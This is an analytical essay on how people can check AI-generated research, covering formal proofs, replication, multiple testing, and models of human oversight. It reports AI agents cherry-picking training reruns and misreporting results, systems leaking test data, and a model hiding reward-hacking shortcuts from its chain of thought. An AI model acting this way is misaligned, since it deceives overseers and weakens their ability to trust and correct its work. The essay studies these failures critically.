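Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, analyse a loop of this kind mathematically. A generator proposes candidates, a checker accepts some, and the system keeps the accepted ones and retrains the generator on them. Their first theorem gives sufficient conditions for the system to collect every truth in a finite field and nothing false:

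- The system never forgets a true discovery.
- Every truth it hasn't found keeps getting enough chances to appear.
- The checker's chance of accepting a true candidate never falls below some fixed minimum.
- The checker never accepts a false candidate.

The third condition allows the checker to reject many truths, which only slows the process down. No real experiment meets the fourth condition, which allows no mistakes.

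They then ask what happens when the checker does make mistakes. Let M be the chance that a new candidate is a truth the system doesn't yet have, and U the chance that it is false. Let r be the chance that the checker accepts such a truth, and δ the false-pass rate. When repeats within a batch are rare, the ratio of false additions to true ones is about

δU / (rM)

To keep the false share of new additions below some limit c, it is enough that

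δ ≤ (rM / U) × c / (1 − c)

With r at 90 per cent, M at 1 per cent, U at 99 per cent and a limit of one false addition in ten, the tolerable false-pass rate is about 0.1 per cent, as in the third row of the table. As the system finds the easier truths, M falls. If M drops to 0.01 per cent and U stays about the same, the tolerable rate drops to about 0.001 per cent, or one in 100,000. Avestimehr and colleagues call this the contamination trap. A check that was strict enough at the start of a project can become too lax as the project succeeds.

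Retraining can compound the damage, because the generator becomes more likely to repeat an accepted falsehood that keeps earning a high score. Avestimehr and colleagues prove that pulling the generator back towards a fixed starting distribution in every round limits this effect, though it doesn't remove falsehoods the system has already accepted. Their model is highly simplified and isn't meant to describe how a real neural network changes during training. It also doesn't predict false-pass rates in practice, which depend on the kind of check.

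### Proof, and what it proves

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) ranks the checks used on AI-run research from strongest to weakest. Formal proof comes first, followed by tests that a computer can run and by physical measurements. Human judgement is near the bottom, and an AI model's opinion of its own work comes last. A piece of research usually needs several kinds of check because it makes several claims. Ding and colleagues warn that a strongly checked claim can make a weakly checked one beside it seem more credible than it should.

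Until recently, writing a formal proof, one detailed enough for a computer to check, took too much labour to be routine. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which its AI had written in 11 days. The proof is 13 million lines long and written in Lean, the most popular language for such proofs among mathematicians.

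The computer certifies only the formal statement at the top of the proof, which may differ from what people meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example with Fermat's theorem. The code states that for natural numbers a, b and c, and any n of at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. This is false in Lean because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. But the statement looks right, and Lean accepts it as well-formed.

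People would notice that slip, because Lean should reject any attempted proof of a false statement. A true statement that is weaker than intended is more dangerous. If the statement covered only positive numbers and values of n that are multiples of 4, it would be true, and Fermat had the means to prove it. Lean would correctly certify the proof, but a careless reader might think it had certified the whole theorem.

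An expert can quickly read a two-line statement, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. The company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a family of algebraic structures. Its formal statement relies on definitions in about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. According to the Xena post, its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of these definitions. The best evidence that these definitions are right is that the proof works, since a mistake in them would probably have made the theorem false.

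These distinctions were tested at scale on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with full or partial solutions to 372 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. By OpenAI's account, the model had fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27 per cent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promised procedures for revising the papers. On 7 October the company withdrew three of them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated the argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Three days later, Leech and colleagues wrote that 14 others had needed repairs, which they consider normal in advanced mathematics.

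About 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn ones did. Lean catches mistakes like sign errors, so this is good evidence for the value of formal proof. The withdrawal rate among the roughly 400 manuscripts without code was below 1 per cent, though this reflects only the errors that somebody had found.

The Lean code did not always include a formal proof of the main result. According to Xena, 290 of the theorems came with code, but in about 38 cases the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not said that the code covered more. As of mid-November, nobody had systematically compared the formal statements with the papers, although the writer at Xena saw no reason to expect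 failures.

People also have to run the code. When Anthropic asked the writer to look at its proof of Fermat's theorem, the writer's computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Most readers will therefore take such results on trust. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, accepts theorems that Lean has checked, but argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that this is basically an appeal to authority. He doesn't think he knows a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. He is right about what an individual reader knows. But unlike with most authorities, anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check without asking OpenAI or Anthropic for permission.

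### Replication, experiment and judgement

Outside mathematics, a check nearly always has some chance of accepting a false idea, and independent replication is the best way to reduce that chance. In the first row of the table, 585 hypotheses passed the check. If a second laboratory repeats the test on all 585 with the same error rates, about 81 true hypotheses and 25 false ones will pass again. The share that are true rises from 15 to 77 per cent, with 585 extra tests. This assumes that the second laboratory's errors are independent of the first's. A glowing compound that caused a false positive in the first assay will cause one in an identical assay too, so it helps if the second laboratory uses a different method.

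Developers of AI systems that carry out research often don't release everything needed to reproduce a particular run, even though AI research should be easy to replicate because so much of it is software. Ding and colleagues examined 24 of these systems, most of them in computing. Developers had released the code for about 83 per cent, but they had released random seeds (the starting numbers that fix a program's random choices) or run logs for only about 38 per cent. A check that the results were new was also reported for only about 38 per cent. The people who classified the systems agreed less about novelty checks than about released code.

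A single experiment is weaker than a replicated one, but its result doesn't depend on how persuasively the AI system writes. However, it answers a narrow question. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, was reported to have made dozens of inorganic compounds, but later scrutiny raised doubts about how it had identified them. Even a correct measurement shows that something happened without showing why. Ding and colleagues point out that an AI system can run a correct procedure, get a real result and attach an explanation that the experiment never tested. The biologist in the liver-scarring example could confirm that a compound reduces scarring and still be wrong about the mechanism.

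Experts can judge what no instrument can measure, including whether a result is interesting, but they often disagree. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, tested its reviewing in 2014 and 2021 by sending the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. NeurIPS doesn't ask its reviewers to verify every line, so a paper can pass without anyone checking its details.

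### How checking fared on AI-run research

Two studies from 2026 gave AI agents whole research projects and examined the results closely. In the first, the research group Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently published. The human technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, lets a model learn from its own mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen it. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access, and was asked to beat a strong existing method.

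*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human technique's gain on a generous reading. Sol's method also slowed training, and the paper's estimate falls to 15 per cent after correcting for this and counting only the legitimate part of the method. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

The models' write-ups gave a different impression. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, giving random variation more chances to make a useless method look good. If a method's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, even if the method does nothing. The transcripts show that both models recognised that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the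 model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all.

Scoring a trained model is about as clearly defined as a task can be, and the reported scores were real. But the AI systems had chosen which scores to report in a misleading way, and nobody could detect this from the scores alone. Owen and Bye concluded that a person would have to check all of an AI system's research carefully, which removes much of the benefit of delegating it. They were able to check the work in this case because they had the transcripts and knew what a good answer looked like.

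A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, has since scored higher on the same task, but it had probably seen the human technique in training, and it didn't mention that it had built on earlier work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published by the evaluation group METR in November, found that such abilities were improving fast and becoming harder to measure. But models did less well on everyday work at Epoch AI. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the group's own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

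The second study relied on expert judgement, under unusually good conditions. Kirgis and colleagues took the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. One was about the personas that language models can adopt and how far people can control them, and the other was about how to detect that a table of data has drifted away from the kind a model was prepared for. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, along with $3,000 of model use and separate credit for experiments. The original authors then graded the agent's papers from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept).

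The papers scored 2 and 1. The agents had done the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, with help on only one software bug. Their first hypotheses resembled those of the human researchers, but they dropped these hypotheses after small, weak tests and wrote up the failures as findings. In the second paper, the agent tried a few signals without success and concluded that no signal of that kind could work. One of the original authors, Viet Nguyen, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way.

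The agents also sent their drafts to AI reviewers, and the results give Christiano some support. A reviewing agent that saw only the finished paper never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the faults that the human experts later raised. So the AI could recognise bad research better than it could produce good research. But both papers deserved rejection, so Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the reviewer was judging quality or would have rejected anything. The reviewer also listed the fatal faults among many minor ones, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. A more lenient outside AI reviewer recommended accepting some early drafts. Both agents gave that verdict too much weight and cited it in their final reports.

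The human experts were much better at telling which faults mattered. They knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches, but the faults they found were plain enough that any bias probably didn't change the verdict. These experts, the most reliable checkers in either study, had already done the research themselves. Each had spent months on the same question, and the grading took days, which is why the study covers only two papers.

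## What can a checker not see when the origin of an idea is opaque?

Few checkers will have done the research themselves. People who spend months working out a hypothesis also know which other ideas failed, which ones they never tried, why this one seemed promising and what to ask next. A checker who receives only the finished hypothesis and its evidence has to get this knowledge some other way or do without it.

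### How many ideas were tried

Suppose the biologist studying liver scarring receives a hypothesis with a test result attached. The result is significant at the 5 per cent level, meaning that the test has a false-pass rate of one in twenty. If the system tested nothing else, that is respectable evidence. But suppose it tested 20 false hypotheses and passed on only the successes. Each has a 95 per cent chance of failing, so if the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

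1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 per cent

The biologist would see the same thing in both cases, and nobody can correct for the number of tests without knowing it. With 20 tests, the simplest correction is to divide the 5 per cent threshold by 20 and require each hypothesis to pass at the 0.25 per cent level. That brings the chance of any false pass back to just under 5 per cent.

The number of tests matters most when they all concern one claim. Suppose the compound has a 50 per cent chance of working, and the system measures scarring in 20 ways and reports whichever measure improved. A working compound is certain to improve at least one measure, but a useless one has a 64 per cent chance of doing so too. A reported improvement therefore raises the probability that the compound works from 50 to only about 61 per cent. If the system had chosen one measure in advance, and a working compound would pass that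 test 90 per cent of the time, a similar-looking result would have raised the probability to about 95 per cent.

With 20 separate hypotheses the effect is less direct, because the number tried doesn't by itself change the share of accepted hypotheses that are true. But that number is often a clue to how plausible each hypothesis was. This connects the statistics to an old philosophical dispute about whether evidence supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it than when someone built the theory to fit the evidence (accommodation).

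According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), the nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell held that a theory can't predict a surprising result by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress only the "ignorant vulgar". The economist John Maynard Keynes later argued that prediction seems to matter because people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason for it. That reason supports the hypothesis, and the timing adds nothing. If Keynes is right, timing is a poor guide to the merit of machine-generated hypotheses, because a system can propose hundreds before seeing the data with little reason for any of them.

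The philosopher Patrick Maher defended the value of prediction with a thought experiment. One person watches 99 tosses of a coin, writes down the apparently random results and adds a guess that the next toss will be heads. A second person predicts the same 100 results before the first toss, and the first 99 predictions turn out to be right. Most people would trust the second person's last prediction far more. The chance of getting 99 tosses right by luck is (1/2)⁹⁹, or about one in 630 billion billion billion, so this person much more likely has a reliable method, even if such methods are rare.

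That conclusion depends on how many people were guessing. Ten tosses can come out in 1,024 ways, and an AI system could write down every sequence in advance, then present the one that matched. That sequence would be a real prediction, made before the evidence existed, but the system's odds of predicting the eleventh toss would still be even. A checker who saw only the winning sequence couldn't distinguish this system from one that can predict coin tosses.

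Human researchers have made the same mistake on their own. The encyclopedia cites a study that compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail biting. It found several high correlations, but with so many comparisons, some would probably have appeared by chance. The philosopher Deborah Mayo says that such correlations have not passed a severe test, meaning one that a false hypothesis would probably fail. But Mayo doesn't object to every claim built from data. A class's average exam score is bound to fit the scores it was calculated from, and it is still correct. The checker therefore needs to know whether the data led to the claim and, if so, how.

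Fresh data can make up for most of this loss. A sequence that won by luck has a one in 1,024 chance of also matching the next ten tosses, no matter how many sequences the system wrote down earlier. In the scarring example, passing one new test, on a measure the biologist picks beforehand, would raise the probability from 61 to about 97 per cent. But the data have to be new to the system, and the system must get only one try at them.

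A valid proof establishes its theorem regardless of how many attempts came before it. The theorem about knots would be no less true if the team had trained a thousand networks before finding the pattern. But the number of attempts still matters if the checker sometimes accepts flawed proofs. A human referee who accepts one flawed proof in twenty has a 64 per cent chance of accepting at least one out of 20 flawed proofs.

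Most research falls between those cases, and people may have neither a proof nor the money for a new experiment. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) describes an evaluation of two open-source systems that write scientific papers. The evaluators found that the systems chose favourable benchmarks, let test data leak into training, misused metrics and selected results after seeing them. People could easily miss these faults in the finished papers, and the evaluators needed the code and the logs of the whole process to detect them. So checkers can sometimes find out how results were selected, but only if someone has kept the records.

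*The Socratic PAUSE* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) uses "loss of provenance" for the point at which people can no longer easily reconstruct where a contribution came from and how it changed. During a long exchange with an AI system, a published finding, the researcher's reading of it and the system's suggestion can merge into a single explanation. The researcher may then count the suggestion as extra support for the finding, even though the system got it from the same paper. Checking the relevant passage in the paper fixes that error, but it doesn't reveal how many other explanations the system discarded.

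### The alternatives that nobody showed

A complete record of the tests would still cover only the hypotheses that somebody thought of. Scientists often argue that a hypothesis is probably true because it explains the evidence better than its rivals do, which philosophers call inference to the best explanation. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen objected that the best available theory may be "the best of a bad lot". In *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference*, Ladyman, Douven and colleagues (1997) explain that the best explanation on a list is probably true only if the truth is probably on the list. People who take this for granted are assuming what they call privilege, a tendency to hit upon the right hypotheses.

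The biologist can choose the true cause from an AI system's shortlist only if the system generates it and then ranks it high enough. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the system's 300 hypotheses include the true cause of the scarring and, if they do, a 50 per cent chance that the ranking keeps it in the top five. The top five then include the true cause only 40 per cent of the time. However good the biologist is at comparing explanations, the best of the five is more likely to be false than true.

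In 2006 the philosopher Kyle Stanford gave a historical version of the objection, which he called the problem of unconceived alternatives. Scientists have repeatedly accepted the best theory they could think of while missing others that fitted the evidence of the time just as well and that later scientists accepted. For example, Darwin explained heredity by particles that travel from all parts of a parent's body to its reproductive organs. He never seriously considered that parents and offspring might be alike because both develop from the same inherited material.

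*Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* sets out two replies by the philosopher Peter Lipton. The first is that people can turn any comparison into an absolute judgement, for instance by comparing a hypothesis with its negation, since one of the two must be true. But the biologist would then have to judge how likely it is that the true cause is missing from the list, and the list gives little help with that. The second is that people who can tell which explanation is best must already be well placed to think of the true one. This may be true of scientists who draw up their own lists, but the biologist's skill in comparing five hypotheses is no evidence that the system included the right one.

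Two other replies also fit human inquiry better than they fit this arrangement. Davey (2024) argues in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations* that people may infer the best explanation only once they have justified beliefs about the whole set of easily available ones, which happens fairly late in an inquiry. The biologist doesn't meet that condition, having read only five of the 300 explanations. The philosopher Valeriano Iranzo sees no reason to believe that, as a rule, a better explanation lies outside the available lot. Here, though, 295 other explanations certainly exist, and whether one of them is better depends on a ranking that the biologist can't assess.

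Experiments reduce this problem, because an experiment can refute all five hypotheses, and a strong positive result supports a hypothesis directly rather than only ranking it above the other four. The objection matters more when the evidence doesn't settle the question. For example, if a compound does reduce scarring, the biologist still has to choose among explanations of how it works.

Even a conclusive test may not show whether there was a better option. In the travelling salesman problem, for example, a salesman has to visit each of 20 cities once and return home. If somebody proposes a route and says that it is no longer than 1,000 kilometres, anyone can confirm this by adding up 20 distances. Confirming that no shorter route exists is much harder, since there are about 60 million billion possible round trips. Clever methods can find the best route for much larger maps, but nobody knows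 a quick check that works for every map. Most computer scientists doubt that there is always a short proof that no shorter route exists, because then every "no" answer to a problem in NP would have a short proof too.

The generator can sometimes supply partial evidence about the alternatives. Every round trip uses two roads at each city, so no route can be shorter than half the sum of the two shortest roads at every city. If that comes to 960 kilometres, the proposed 1,000-kilometre route is at most 40 kilometres longer than the best one, and the checker can confirm this without examining any other route. Few research questions allow such a bound. For example, nobody can calculate how much better the best untested drug target might be.

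Human researchers also overlook alternatives, and all of Stanford's historical evidence is about human researchers. The Imperial College team spent years assuming that its bacterial DNA could take phage tails only from inside the same cell. So the bad lot objection is no reason to prefer lists that people wrote, and the lists of a system that has read far more than any person may well include the truth more often. But the checker of a system's list loses a sense of its limits. Researchers who compile their own list know roughly where they looked and what they dismissed. The biologist could regain some of this knowledge by reading the other 295 hypotheses, but that would take much of the time the system was supposed to save.

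### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

The biologist might try to fill these gaps by reading the system's rationale. AI systems usually give reasons for their answers, and many also write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Safety researchers read this text to find out how a model reached its answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reported that the chains of thought of models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet do not always reflect how the models reached their answers.

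A mistake at Google showed how training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. Developers often train models by rewarding success on tasks, and models sometimes learn shortcuts that earn the reward, such as writing a program that passes the tests without solving the problem. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) states that the share of shortcuts the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of training to 36.4 per cent by the end. Words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 per cent more common.

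If those signs track the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46. Someone who watched only the wording would have thought the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run where the written reasoning was hidden from the grader, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

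This was a small run, and Google didn't use it for any model it released. Even at the end, nearly two thirds of the model's shortcuts were mentioned in its reasoning, so the text was still worth reading. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) give the result as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. But accidental pressure may not be the only problem. In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng (2026) notes that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scores higher than any current model on a benchmark of how well models can control their chain of thought. A model with that ability could also keep things out of its chain of thought.

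People are often wrong about their own reasons too. In an experiment the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left one. When the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned the position. Psychologists call a sincere but false account of one's own behaviour confabulation.

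Mo argues that science can tolerate human confabulation because people face consequences. Scientists who give unreliable explanations lose credibility, colleagues can exclude them for misconduct, and anybody can ask them follow-up questions. An AI system has no career to protect, and its answers may not reflect how it reached its result.

This is right about misconduct but less convincing about confabulation. A good reputation gives people a reason to report honestly what they know and to make claims that will survive a test, but it doesn't help them see into their own minds. Nobody could check Kekulé's story of the snake, and that did chemistry no harm. AI companies have reputations as well, and OpenAI withdrew its three faulty manuscripts within a day. The more important difference is that a colleague who tried 20 measures of scarring will usually remember doing so and admit it when asked,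 while an AI system may have no memory of earlier sessions and can give a fluent answer anyway.

How much the checker loses here depends on how they use the rationale. If the biologist treats it as an argument and examines each step, Duede's defence applies, and it makes no difference whether the system really reasoned that way. But sometimes the biologist has to treat the rationale as testimony about facts that the argument doesn't contain, such as how many analyses the system ran, whether it had already seen the answer, and whether it exploited a flaw in the test. The biologist can establish these facts only from a reliable record, not from the system's own account of its reasons.

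### Understanding, and the next question

Someone can verify a result completely without understanding it. Celik and Al-Hashimi mention an AI-generated proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code. Independent researchers reported that a computer could check it within hours, but they expect that understanding it may take years.

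In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration, which Tao (2026) posted under the title *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major open problems, but argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign that somebody had a new insight. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the solution, until students could learn it from a textbook. This work also trained people to ask new questions. The medallists warn that ideas may stop passing from one mathematician to another if AI companies produce solutions faster than mathematicians can absorb them.

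Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) contains two objections. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, expects that mathematicians will interpret AI-generated proofs afterwards, as they do with difficult human ones. They already rely on theorems they haven't fully digested, such as the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof is too long for any one person to absorb. Nguyen thinks a flood of proofs could be useful because it would force people to decide what is worth understanding. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher at LMU Munich, asks why anyone should assume that AI will be very good at proving theorems but remain bad at explaining them. Doğan also points out that universities spent decades rewarding mathematicians for the number of papers they published.

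There is already good evidence that people can come to understand an AI's proof after the fact. Within weeks of OpenAI's proof about matrix multiplication, outside researchers had found simpler arguments and extended the result. But this was one celebrated theorem that many experts wanted to work on. If one team spent four weeks on each of the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release, it would need more than 28 years. Most of those results may not deserve the effort, as Nguyen's argument implies, but somebody has to understand them at least a little to know which ones do.

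Incentives are a further obstacle, because mathematicians have earned most of their credit by proving things first. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes giving similar academic credit for "motivated explanations", which let a reader see why someone would think of trying each step in a proof. Such an explanation restores much of what an opaque origin hides. It doesn't have to describe how the AI system found the proof, since any route that a person could have followed is enough. Readers can test the explanation without trusting whoever wrote it, by trying to solve a related problem with what they have learned.

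A later explanation doesn't replace everything that people learn by working on a problem themselves. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, describes trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about the age of 11. Gowers wrote down the cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 and took the differences between neighbours, which are 7, 19, 37 and 61. The differences between those are 12, 18 and 24, which go up by 6 each time. In general, taking differences of nth powers n times gives the constant n!, which is 1 × 2 × … × n. The discovery didn't help prove Fermat's theorem, but when Gowers later learned about such sequences in class, they made much more sense than they would have otherwise.

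Gowers agrees with the medallists that people learn a lot from problems they fail to solve, but they disagree about what mathematics is for. Gowers thinks some mathematicians solve problems mainly to gain understanding, while others value understanding mainly because it helps them solve problems. The second group loses something when an AI system solves their problem first, even if it explains the solution perfectly.

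The effect on training matters most for checking. Celik and Al-Hashimi note that junior researchers may still be acquiring the knowledge they need to recognise a bad answer. If people acquire much of that knowledge by coming up with ideas and watching them fail, a generation of researchers who only check ideas could be worse at checking them. There is little direct evidence for this. Celik and Al-Hashimi cite a survey of 319 knowledge workers, in which people with more confidence in generative AI reported putting less effort into critical thinking. The survey can't show that confidence caused the lower effort, and it relied on self-reports and didn't measure how many errors people caught.

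## How much control does a right to approve or reject give?

Suppose the biologist's checks never fail, and the laboratory starts nothing without the biologist's approval. No false hypothesis would get through, but the biologist would still be choosing from five hypotheses that an AI system had picked out of 300. The biologist can keep ideas out by checking accurately, but needs more than that to decide what the laboratory works on.

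### Being in the loop

Philosophers took up this problem because of autonomous weapons. Liu and Xu (2025) write in *Human-controllable AI* that the campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on British weapons. The idea was a central theme of United Nations talks by 2014, but governments and scholars still have not agreed on a definition.

A system can easily have a person in the loop without giving that person meaningful control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, describe an operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on. The operator affects what happens, but has too little information and too few options to control it. The paper proposes two conditions that a system must meet for human control to be meaningful.

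The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people behind it and to the facts those reasons depend on, even when circumstances change. One program sorted photographs of wolves and huskies correctly, but it relied on snow in the background and would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. The second condition, tracing, requires at least one designer or user to understand what the system can do and to recognise that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

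Neither condition requires anyone to approve each action, and approval doesn't guarantee either of them. Suppose the biologist's laboratory stops looking for a drug and starts trying to understand how scarring begins. If the system would still rank the same five hypotheses highest, it isn't tracking the laboratory's reasons, even though the biologist can reject all five. Tracing can also fail if the engineers know the weaknesses of the ranking but assume that scientists choose the direction of research, while the biologist accepts responsibility for the choice but believes that the top five are the best five. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same gap between programmers and military commanders.

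*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, not counting goals that would come about anyway. The biologist sets a goal by typing in a question about scarring, but the laboratory's next three years depend mostly on lower-level goals, such as which protein to study. A right of approval lets the biologist refuse a lower-level goal that the system suggests, but not set a different one.

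### A take-it-or-leave-it offer

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models this situation using votes on public spending, such as school budget referendums in American towns. A school board proposes a budget, and voters accept or reject it. If they reject it, a budget set by law applies instead. Romer and Rosenthal call the proposing party the agenda setter. They assume that voters know exactly what they are voting on, so none of the model's results depend on errors in checking.

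In an example with a single overseer, the options are points on a line. The overseer's ideal is 0, and the further an option is from 0 in either direction, the worse it is for the overseer. The proposer's ideal is +10. If the overseer rejects the proposal, the outcome is the fallback, at −4.

The overseer will accept anything between −4 and +4, because anything in that range is closer to 0 than the fallback is. The proposer knows this and offers just under +4. The overseer accepts and gains almost nothing, since the result is slightly less than 4 away from 0 instead of exactly 4. Most of the options between −4 and +4 would have suited the overseer much better, but the proposer didn't offer them. A right to make counterproposals would change the result, because the overseer could propose 0.

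| Fallback | Proposer's ideal | Accepted proposal | Overseer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | +10 | just under +4 | almost 0 |
| −1 | +10 | just under +1 | almost 0 |
| −4 | +1 | +1 | 3 |
| −4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

A better fallback narrows the range of proposals that the overseer will accept. With a fallback of −1, the overseer again gains almost nothing over it, but ends up within 1 of the ideal instead of within 4. In the last two rows, the proposer's aims are close to the overseer's, and the proposer's monopoly does little or no harm. The right to reject still helps in the first row, since without it the proposer would choose +10.

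Romer and Rosenthal illustrate the effect of the fallback with a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement voters will approve, even if the old bridge's condition has no bearing on the right size for a new one. They planned to test the model in Oregon, where a school district's fallback budget depended on its tax base in 1916. Under the model, districts with a low fallback should spend more, other things being equal.

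In research, the fallback is whatever the laboratory would do if it rejected the system's list. A laboratory with a good hypothesis of its own can reject a mediocre one from the system and test its own instead. But if it has relied on the system for years and stopped developing its own ideas, it may have nothing else to test. So the more a laboratory depends on machine-generated ideas, the less control it gets from the right to reject them, even if it still checks them perfectly.

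Requiring more approvals doesn't always give the approver more control. Romer and Rosenthal show that most voters can be better off when officials can raise some tax without asking them, because then a "no" vote doesn't close the schools. For the same reason, they were sceptical of a plan to make the United States Congress review federal programmes from a starting budget of zero. They thought committees overloaded with reviews might become lax, and agencies could then exploit the threat of a zero budget for programmes most members wanted to keep.

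### Knowing one option and knowing them all

The overseer in the setter model knows what every option is worth, but in research the person with the right to decide often knows less than whoever makes the proposals. Aghion and Tirole (1997) modelled that case in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, which gave the terms formal authority (the right to decide) and real authority (effective control over the decision) their usual meaning in economics.

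A principal, such as a thesis adviser, has formal authority over which project to pursue. An agent, such as a student, looks for projects and recommends one. There are at least three possible projects. They look alike at first, and some are so bad that neither party would pick one blindly. The principal's expected payoff is

EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

The symbols have these meanings:

- B is the value to the principal of the project that is best for the principal.
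- E is the chance that the principal learns what all the candidate projects are worth.
- e is the chance that the agent learns this.
- α is the share of B that the principal can expect from the agent's favourite project. It is above 0 and at most 1, and measures how closely their interests match.
- g(E) is what it costs the principal to find out.

The first term covers the case where the principal is informed and picks the best project. The second covers the case where only the agent is informed, and the principal approves the agent's favourite because it is worth more than doing nothing. If neither is informed, no project goes ahead.

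Suppose B is 100, E is 10 per cent and e is 90 per cent. If α is 0.6, the principal's payoff before subtracting the cost of effort is 10 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 100, or 58.6. If α is 0.3, the payoff is 34.3. In both cases the agent has real authority 81 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9), although the principal has the right to overrule every recommendation.

| Principal's chance of knowing all the projects (E) | Agent has real authority | Payoff if α = 0.9 | Payoff if α = 0.6 | Payoff if α = 0.3 |
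|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 90.5 | 77 | 63.5 |
| 10% | 81% | 82.9 | 58.6 | 34.3 |
| 0% | 90% | 81 | 54 | 27 |

The bottom row comes closest to verification-only oversight. E measures knowledge of all the candidates, so someone who can check every proposal can still have a low E. Aghion and Tirole include the case where the principal can verify the recommended project's value instantly and at no cost. The formula stays the same, because the principal learns that this project is good but still has nothing to compare it with. Likewise, the biologist could prove that the second hypothesis on the list is true without learning anything about the 295 that the system left out.

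Perfect verification gives some protection. Aghion and Tirole point out that if one of the projects the agent might recommend would harm the principal, the principal can refuse to approve anything until the agent supplies evidence that the recommended project isn't the harmful one. The right to approve therefore works well for avoiding harmful projects and poorly for finding the best one. How much the principal loses by not getting the best project depends mainly on α. When their interests are closely matched, the principal in the bottom row still gets 81 out of a possible 100 without any effort.

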